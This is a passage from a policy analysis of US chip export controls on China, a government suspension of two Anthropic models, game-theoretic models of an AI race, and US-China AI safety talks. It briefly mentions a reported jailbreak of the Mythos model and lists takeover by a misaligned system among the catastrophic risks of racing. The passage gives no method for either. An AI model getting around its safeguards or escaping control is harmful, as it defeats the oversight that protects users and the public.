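The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more computing power than a set limit, equal to about 750 H100s or H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The biggest models need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the rule should prevent frontier training without restricting small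 customers.

Congress is close to tightening export controls further. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to add three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet passed this one.

- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
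- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, and of anything comparable for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips.

According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), a House committee voted 42 to 0 in March for an earlier, less strict version of the Chip Security Act that didn't require location tracking or a remote off switch. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But shortly before the approval in December, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can report where their chips are. This suggests that location checks on at least some existing chips don't need new hardware, which would keep the cost down.

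### How much compute do the controls deny China?

The best-known estimates come from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The think tank, which supports tight controls, projected how much compute each country would add in 2026, measured in B300s, Nvidia's best chip at the time. It assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000, and that buyers in the United States would get 75% of the American chips that didn't go to China. If none went to China, American buyers would get about 5.2 million, or 31 times China's own production.

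The table gives the results if some American chips do reach China.

| American chips that reach China in 2026 | Amount, in millions of B300s | US growth in compute compared with China's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 times |
| Smuggled chips only | 0.3 | 11 to 12 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.1 | 3.3 to 4 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| 45% of all American AI chips | 3.1 | China ahead by 1.1 times |

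The high end of each range applies if factories can make extra chips for China, and the low end applies if they can't, so that every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. China's share of Nvidia's revenue was 26% before the controls, and the 45% figure applies if Chinese companies would stockpile chips.

The figure of 31 is uncertain because it depends on Chinese chip production, which is small and uncertain itself. If Chinese companies made twice as many chips as expected, the American advantage would fall to about 15 times. The smuggling estimate is also rough. It starts from a figure of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and assumes that they were all H100s and that smugglers would get the same share of production in 2026. The effect of large sales to China is much more certain. Doubling Chinese production would only lower the 2.4 in the fourth row to about 2.3, because most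 of China's new chips would be American.

These estimates also cover only new chips. The Institute for Progress put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about five to one, so even a year of large sales would change the total balance less than it changes the balance of new chips. The projection also leaves out rented compute, so when a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, those chips aren't counted as China's.

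The projection assumed sales of a Blackwell chip called the B30A, which Trump never approved. For the weaker H200, the Institute for Progress later estimated that unlimited exports would cut the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. BIS approved a much smaller number, 880,000 chips. If all of them were H200s, they would equal about 230,000 B300s and lower the 31 in the table to about 13, or to 7 or 8 with smuggling. The real effect was smaller still because most of the chips never entered mainland China, and Beijing did more than Washington to keep the H200 out.

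Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that access to chips was the company's biggest obstacle. The New York Times' *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, an opinion piece from December 2025, adds that DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train a model on Chinese chips that summer. A company may blame its suppliers to excuse a weak product, so what companies try to buy is better evidence. Alibaba alone sought about 950,000 American chips and got permission for 75,000.

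The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chip controls are the only American policy capable of slowing China's AI progress. That probably goes too far, because ChinaTalk estimates that China would be twice as far behind if it couldn't learn from American developers, which suggests that better security could also slow it a lot. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite the chip shortage, so the controls haven't produced anything like the multi-year lead that many hawks want.

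### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model in January 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months, which would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed.

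The H800s are a poor test of the current controls, because Nvidia built them to comply with the 2022 rules and sold them legally. R1 does show that those first rules were badly designed. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, which can use more compute.

R1 also doesn't show that Chinese developers use chips better than American ones. Training methods improve everywhere, so a company that matches a rival's model some months later should need less compute to do it. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models are no more efficient overall and that most claims to the contrary miscount the chips. The essay also disputes the idea that scarcity has made Chinese developers cleverer. It argues that if scarcity were good for a country's AI, Americans should welcome safety rules a hundred times stricter than today's, since those would also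 leave developers with less compute.

DeepSeek shows that a country with few chips can still train an excellent model. A training run on 2,048 chips uses a tiny fraction of what China has, and smugglers alone could supply that many. Controls can more easily limit how many experiments a country's researchers run and how many people can use the model afterwards. They are therefore better at slowing the use of AI across China's economy and army than at preventing it from training one dangerous model.

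### Lost sales, rare earths and allies

Nvidia has lost a lot of sales in China. In spring 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell. In the three months to October 2026, its licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue.

How much Nvidia would have earned without the controls depends on whether it could have made more chips. If it could, and China had accounted for 22% of its sales (the share in the Institute for Progress's more cautious sales scenario), its sales there would have been about $30 billion that quarter. If it was already making as many chips as it could, it would have sold roughly the same number to different customers, and the controls cost it very little. Demand for AI chips has been so high that the second case is probably closer to the truth, at least for Nvidia's best products.

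Critics also fear that lower sales will leave chip companies with less to spend on research. This hasn't happened at Nvidia, whose research budget rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, though it might have grown even faster with Chinese revenue. Companies that can't make up for lost Chinese sales with demand from the AI boom are more exposed. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls had lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and that their profits and employment fell. The study covers many technologies besides AI chips, so only part of that loss comes from the policies described here.

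China's most effective retaliation has been to restrict mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened the chip rules, China stopped exporting gallium and germanium to the United States, where manufacturers use them in chips and night-vision equipment. The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing both would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion. That is a small loss for the United States, but losing access to rare earths is a greater threat because China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and makers of cars, missiles and wind turbines need them for magnets.

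In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned. Ten days later China announced rare earth controls that would have covered foreign goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each government suspended its new measure for a year. China had shown that it could make the United States suspend an export control within weeks. Such retaliation may also shift some of the cost of chip controls to American carmakers, and an estimate of Nvidia's lost sales would not include that cost.

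Allies also bear costs, because the most important chipmaking machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. The Match Act originally gave allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions before the United States imposed them on foreign companies directly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Under the latest text, the United States would still negotiate first and then apply pressure. Lawmakers have softened one part to let ASML service its restricted machines in China with American permission.

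Hawks can reply that the controls need allies' cooperation to work. If an American company stops selling a machine and a Japanese rival fills the order, China loses nothing. But repeated pressure could encourage foreign companies to remove American parts from their products, which would eventually weaken the power the Match Act relies on.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia and David Sacks argue that selling chips to China serves American security. They say Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive to switch later, and their money pays for American research instead of Huawei's. Without those customers, Huawei would improve more slowly and be less able to compete abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made a similar case for the H200 when he said the sales would "strengthen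 the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

Sacks therefore opposed a House bill to restrict chip exports, an early version of the AI Overwatch Act. He agreed with a social media post that said the bill would handicap Trump's strategy toward China. Brian Mast, the bill's Republican sponsor, answered that AI chips were a matter of "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). His committee passed the bill 42 to 2.

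Critics of the dependence argument say that China will build its own chips anyway. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. As Astral Codex Ten points out, Beijing can buy American chips for today's models and keep paying Huawei to improve, rather than let Huawei fail because Nvidia is cheaper.

The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei's sales are limited by its manufacturing capacity rather than by demand. In 2025 Huawei made AI chips equivalent to between 40,000 and 146,000 B300s, which was 1% to 4% of American production. Estimates of the share of Huawei's chips that come out of the factory working range from 5% to 20%, while Nvidia's share is probably 60% to 80%. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, competition from Nvidia won't reduce its sales much.

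Events in 2026 weakened the dependence argument, because sales can't keep a country dependent if its government won't let the products in. Washington offered the H200, but Beijing kept most of them out to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Sacks himself had said in December 2025, days after Trump announced the decision to offer the chip, that China was "rejecting" it, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

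But the critics also misjudged China's restrictions on Nvidia chips. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress expected them to be brief or limited, because Chinese companies needed more chips than Huawei could supply. A year later Beijing was still holding most H200s at the border, despite the shortage. Large sales would have cut the American lead sharply only if China had accepted the chips.

Supporters of sales can answer that the controls taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. They are surely partly right, since a company that has lost its supplier twice will pay more for a reliable one. But this is an argument against imposing the controls in 2022. Beijing has already learned the lesson, and approving a chip in December that the next Congress might ban is unlikely to change its mind.

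AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China only chips as good as those it already makes in large numbers. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers anything better than they can buy at home. This would work well if Huawei had plenty of chips to sell. While Huawei is short of chips, American chips of the same quality would still add to China's total, so the compromise also needs a limit on how many are sold, which AI Frontiers accepts.

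### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover chips. They apply to software and technical information as well as physical goods. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, so an export order could cover people who never left the United States.

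It is less clear what Anthropic was exporting. Fable 5's users send questions and get answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any product, software or technology. Anthropic could have made a similar argument, though a model's answer, unlike raw computing power, might contain dangerous technical information.

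The government cited national security but gave its reasons in a private letter. It acted after another company reported a jailbreak of Mythos, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic called this a narrow misunderstanding and said other public models could do the same things. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. According to one news report, based on a single source, officials also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

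Access to the suspended models later resumed, but the episode left other developers with little idea of what might get their own models suspended. Hoefer sets out two possible standards. The government could restrict a model only if it lets an enemy do something that other available models don't, the standard Anthropic appealed to in its defense. Or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

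Restricting only new abilities avoids punishing American companies for something a rival already sells. But officials would have to know what every other model can do, and by the time they were sure, someone might have copied the new one. Restricting any dangerous ability, new or not, is easier but could cover almost every frontier model, since most can help with hacking. Hoefer doesn't choose between the two approaches, but wants the government to publish a standard that links its safety test results to specific restrictions.

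For Anthropic and its American customers, the order was much heavier regulation than SB 53 or any other state law on frontier models. It worked like withdrawing a licence, although the United States doesn't license AI models. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk and for a limited time. Export law has few such protections. Congress exempted it from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and consider comments, so that officials could act quickly against foreign threats.

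Acting quickly matters if a hostile government is about to copy a dangerous model, and officials may have had evidence they couldn't publish. But someone who opposes licensing because officials might be arbitrary or favour certain companies has the same reasons to oppose this use of export controls, however hawkish they are about China.

The order also treated British hospitals, Japanese banks and Chinese spies alike. If foreign customers think they could lose access to an American model overnight, they have a reason to pay for a local or open-weight one, even if it is worse. Sacks's worry that controls drive customers away from American technology is better founded for models than for chips, because these customers had not already decided to stop using American technology, as Beijing had.

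## Does treating AI as a race with China make it less safe?

Some critics would oppose a hawkish policy even if export controls worked perfectly. They fear that developers in both countries will skip safety work to get ahead, and that the winner will build a system it can't control. A simple mathematical model shows how this could happen even if every developer wants to avoid a disaster. The model applies to the United States and China only if China is also racing, or if American policy is likely to make China start racing.

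### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

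The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, no matter how careful the losers were.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

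Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If both teams start with the same safety level *s*, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 becomes 0.01 more likely to win. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a 0.01 chance of disaster, for an average loss of 0.005. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety until *s* falls to 0.5. Both teams stop there, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team would have been twice as well off if both had kept full precautions.

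With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. The table uses this formula and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams, all with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
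| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, because a team that can live with losing has less reason to take risks. More teams usually increase it. A team with four rivals expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by being reckless. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high µ) and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins a large contest.

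More surprisingly, information about the teams' progress makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, which it wouldn't have if it didn't know the race was close. In the model, estimates of how many months China is behind therefore raise the risk. An incident channel would mostly tell the other government what had gone wrong, so this isn't a good argument against one. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

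The model also gives hawks some support. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions. A hawkish policy could lengthen the lead but also increase enmity. To use invented figures, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If chip controls double the lead to 0.4 and raise enmity to 0.8, safety improves to 0.5. If they lengthen the lead only to 0.3 and raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3.

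The model leaves out time. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't build up a lead over several years and then use part of it for testing, as Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that his plan would work. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the American government would care enough about safety to give up some of the country's lead.

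Teams in the model also can't sign agreements or check whether others are keeping them. They all feel the same enmity toward one another, although an American company might mind losing to another American company much less than losing to a Chinese one. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, whereas some real safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The percentages therefore illustrate how a race can go wrong, not how likely a real disaster is.

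### Is racing in a country's own interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They define racing as making AI policy mainly to build AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. They begin by accepting what supporters of racing usually believe, including that AGI could arrive soon and give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.

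Their first argument is that racing increases several risks. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and technical work on alignment would directly prevent only one, a takeover by a misaligned system. A dictator could still misuse an obedient AI, and a country about to lose the race could start a war to stop the winner. Society could also collapse under a series of rapid disruptions, or people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that nobody was in control. Laws, treaties and public debate might reduce these other risks, but a race leaves less time for them to develop.

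If AI could find a rival's nuclear missile submarines, the rival could no longer rely on them to survive a first strike. It might then keep its weapons ready to fire on an ambiguous warning of attack. This could happen even if the AI couldn't find the submarines, as long as the rival believed it could.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, but a worrying result helps only if the developer is willing to stop. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. But if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. This is a good answer to the supporters unless AI systems soon do most of the safety research. Even then, a company in a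 close race would be tempted to use those systems to work on its next model instead.

Winning the race may also bring a smaller advantage than hawks expect. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, which could catch up by stealing its models or slow it down by sabotaging its data centres. Very rapid progress could produce a longer lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems.

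The paper summarises the argument with payoffs for two countries that each decide whether to race. The table shows how the payoffs change as the argument proceeds.

| Step in the argument | Each country, if neither races | Racer, if only one races | Other country, if only one races | Each country, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters of racing believe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the extra risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
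| Add doubts about the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, each country does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same.

The case depends heavily on the last step. In the third row, racing still never leaves a country worse off than holding back. If its rival holds back, the country gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Only the benefits of cooperation make restraint the better choice, so someone who thinks the United States and China will never cooperate could accept every earlier step and still want to race.

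Hawks can also reply that restraint by one country doesn't stop the other from racing. Even in the last row, a country whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Taken literally, the payoffs make restraint the better choice only when the rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs means much, so the exact threshold doesn't matter. But by their own reasoning, restraint stops being the better choice if China is likely enough to race.

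They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and racing convinces it that it has no choice but to race too. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance China would race if the United States held back and a 90% chance if it raced. With the payoffs in the last row, the United States would get 2.5 on average from restraint and 1.2 from racing. If there were an 80% chance of China racing in either case, the United States would get 1.0 from restraint and 1.4 from racing. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much American choices influence Chinese ones.

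A country that holds back could also threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this because it might lead to nuclear war. They prefer agreements with inspections and heavy sanctions for cheating. Large data centres are fairly easy to monitor, but better algorithms may eventually let a country build dangerous AI without one.

Most of the paper's arguments about risk are against rushing AI development. A China hawk can accept them and still support chip controls, unless the controls make China race harder or refuse to cooperate.

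### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He worries that the story creates distrust and could persuade China to start such a race. But he accepts, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

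China's published plans mostly support him. In its "AI+" plan of August 2025, the government set out to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products and public services, with adoption of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, also emphasise leading in industrial uses of AI. China does want to be a world leader in AI, and set 2030 as its target date in a 2017 plan. But leading in useful applications is a different goal from building a superintelligence first and using it to dominate everyone else.

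China's investment also suggests that it isn't racing to build superintelligence. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The next month Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon alone planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025, mostly on AI. The Chinese figures leave out a lot of spending, including local subsidies, but they don't look like a crash programme. Beijing has also kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be a strange choice if its first priority were to build superintelligence as soon as possible.

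Some Chinese companies want to build AGI or superintelligence, a more ambitious goal than those in the government's plans. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective, and they list Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has also described AGI as his company's goal.

But a company can aim for AGI without its government making that a national project. OpenAI did so for years before American politicians talked about a race to build it. Chinese developers also have far less compute than American ones, so they may need much more help from the state to act on their ambitions. The worry for Americans is that Xi could provide that help quickly if he changed his mind.

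Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet appear to be racing, but two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their judgement isn't independent. They point out that there is much less secrecy around AI than there was in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their best models. But secrecy has been growing. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A secret programme would also leave few public traces, although it would still need a lot of chips and electricity.

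There is better evidence that the race is partly a fiction than that it is self-fulfilling. By August 2025 an American commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI and the White House had published a plan for "global dominance". China then issued a plan about adopting AI. If American talk of a race were enough to make China race for superintelligence, that plan would have been a likely place to see it. China could still respond that way later, and American policy has already encouraged it to become independent in chips, which would help it in any future race.

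Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore gives the United States a reason to doubt that it must hurry. But it would not justify assuming that China will stay out of a race, because Chinese decision-makers could change course before outsiders noticed.

### Have hawkish policies prevented cooperation?

A government can deny a rival technology and still get its help with safety. Critics of hawkish policy often argue otherwise, but in its simplest form their argument is wrong. The Biden administration tightened its controls on chip exports to China in October 2023. Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of the most advanced AI. In mid-November, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on the subject. In 2024, each country also co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations.

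These steps achieved little. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The Biden administration never held a second round. The main result of the period was the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States tightened its chip controls again about two weeks later.

China has broken off other talks because of American policy. It suspended military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do, but both cases show that China will sometimes give up talks on a shared danger to punish the United States.

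Cooperation between scientists met another obstacle in November 2024, when the United States launched an international network of government AI safety institutes without China. Three months later, several Chinese universities and research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that serves as their country's counterpart to those institutes. This gives foreign governments a Chinese partner for joint research on safety tests. But the association is a group of existing organisations, not a regulator, so its willingness to talk is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on Chinese developers.

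Government talks resumed in 2026. Officials discussed AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up the incident channel (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

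CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. The name therefore doesn't mean that either government had announced a race to superintelligence.

### What the November meeting produced

Nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help both countries without slowing either down. A good test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, for example, is as useful in Beijing as in Washington, though each government might worry about revealing what its own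 models can do.

The meeting on 19 November produced mostly general promises. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the Chinese account, in which both countries pledged more cooperation on AI and said they would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report published the same day, reports that the governments had still not settled the details of the incident channel they had announced in September. They had scheduled the dialogue for 27 November, so officials would have to work out any detailed agreement on testing after the leaders' meeting.

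The most specific result was the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. An officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's list of targets is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

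Bessent saw no conflict between this understanding and the competition over AI. He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Trump administration had acted on that view three days before the summit with its rule on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug.

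### What controls and talks at the same time can prove

The events of November show that new chip controls don't make talks impossible, but not that the controls do no harm. Nobody can observe what the two governments would have agreed to without the controls. China might have accepted a detailed exchange of safety tests, or it might have had less reason to talk at all.

The second possibility has some support. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" because China needed to stop the spiral of new export controls. If she is right, the controls helped make Xi friendly. But a government that talks in the hope of getting chips may lose interest in AI safety once it gets them or decides it never will. The first AI dialogue took place inside the trade negotiations, which makes such bargaining easier.

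Hawkish policies could leave modest talks unharmed and still make a treaty limiting AI training much harder. A channel for reporting AI incidents requires little trust, since neither government has to give up any capability to use it. A binding limit on training would require each country to let the other monitor its largest data centres, and a Chinese government that believes the United States wants to keep it permanently behind would have more reason to suspect the inspectors of spying. This hasn't been tested, because the two governments have never seriously negotiated such a treaty.

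Besides hostility to China, opposition to regulation is an obstacle to a treaty. At the same summit where he called Xi his friend, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A president can want good relations with Beijing and still refuse international rules because he dislikes regulation. In that case, a less hawkish policy might make talks friendlier without making binding limits more likely.

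A serious dispute over chips may come soon, since the trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times, and Congress is close to tightening chip controls again. If the incident channel is working by then and survives the dispute, hawks will have much better evidence that denial and cooperation can coexist. If China suspends the channel, as it suspended arms control talks in 2024, critics will have their first clear example of a hawkish policy ending cooperation on AI safety.

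## How do these positions divide people who work on AI governance?

A person's view on regulation doesn't predict their view on China very well. Anthropic and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they financed opposite sides in the 2026 midterms because they disagree about safety rules. The table sorts some well-known people and groups by what they have said on each question.

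| | Hawkish toward China | Not hawkish toward China |
|---|---|---|
| Want binding safety rules for AI developers | Anthropic, Scott Alexander | Pause AI, Gilad Abiri |
| Oppose most such rules | Andreessen Horowitz | Nvidia, David Sacks |

People in the same row can still disagree about a particular bill, because binding rules range from SB 53, which Alexander defends, to the worldwide halt that Pause AI wants.

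Anthropic has moved toward stricter rules. It gave SB 1047 only qualified support in 2024, and in 2025 it asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. By July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested an agency like the one that regulates American aviation. The agency would have the power to test frontier models and stop a dangerous release, which is close to licensing.

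Sacks is a poor fit for his place in the table because he also wants to beat China. Transformer quotes him as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He expects to achieve this by selling technology that hawks want to withhold. Nvidia similarly says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Its view on safety rules is less clear, because most of its lobbying is about chips.

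Andreessen Horowitz's position on AI regulation is clearer than its position on China. Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, but he did so while arguing against regulating American companies. Someone who agrees with him could still want to sell chips to China.

The Trump administration doesn't hold any of these positions for long. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes how officials who had mocked Biden's approach to AI as regulatory overreach for two years took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline with a single letter. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in Biden's White House, says on the podcast that his colleagues had generally avoided applying such controls to foreigners living in the United States because they feared hurting American business. In that respect, Trump's order was stricter than Biden's policy.

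### The beliefs behind each position

People's positions depend mostly on four beliefs: how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how bad a Chinese win would be, and how far governments can be trusted. The table shows the combination of beliefs that leads most naturally to each position, though few people hold exactly these views.

| Position | Powerful AI | Alignment | A Chinese win | Governments |
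|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a hawkish policy | Within a few years | Hard, but some extra months of work would help | Very bad, perhaps a permanent dictatorship | Democracies can use a lead responsibly if the law limits them |
| Rules without a hawkish policy | Perhaps soon | So hard that the winner may lose control | Bad, but not as bad as a reckless race | Rivals can make agreements and check them |
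| A hawkish policy without rules | Soon or gradually | Developers can manage it | Very bad | Regulators at home do more harm than good |
| Neither | Not soon | Not urgent | A loss of markets and influence | Officials are bad at controlling technology |

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect whether people support selling chips to China. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he is right, China is not about to reach AGI first, and a lead of a few months matters less than whose chips and software the world uses, so selling chips to China looks sensible. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 would consider the same sale reckless.

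Amodei and Pause AI disagree more about how hard alignment is than about China. If making a superintelligent system safe takes one extra year of work, a country with an 18-month lead could do the work and still finish first, so the lead is worth protecting. If it takes 20 years, no realistic lead is long enough, and only an agreement that binds everyone would help. Someone in Pause AI who came to believe the first estimate would have a reason to care about chip controls.

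Pause AI also has to trust governments a great deal. Astral Codex Ten quotes its argument that Beijing should want a treaty that guarantees other countries will stop and has enough enforcement behind it. Someone who fears misalignment but doubts that any government could enforce such a treaty is left with more modest options, such as transparency laws and better security.

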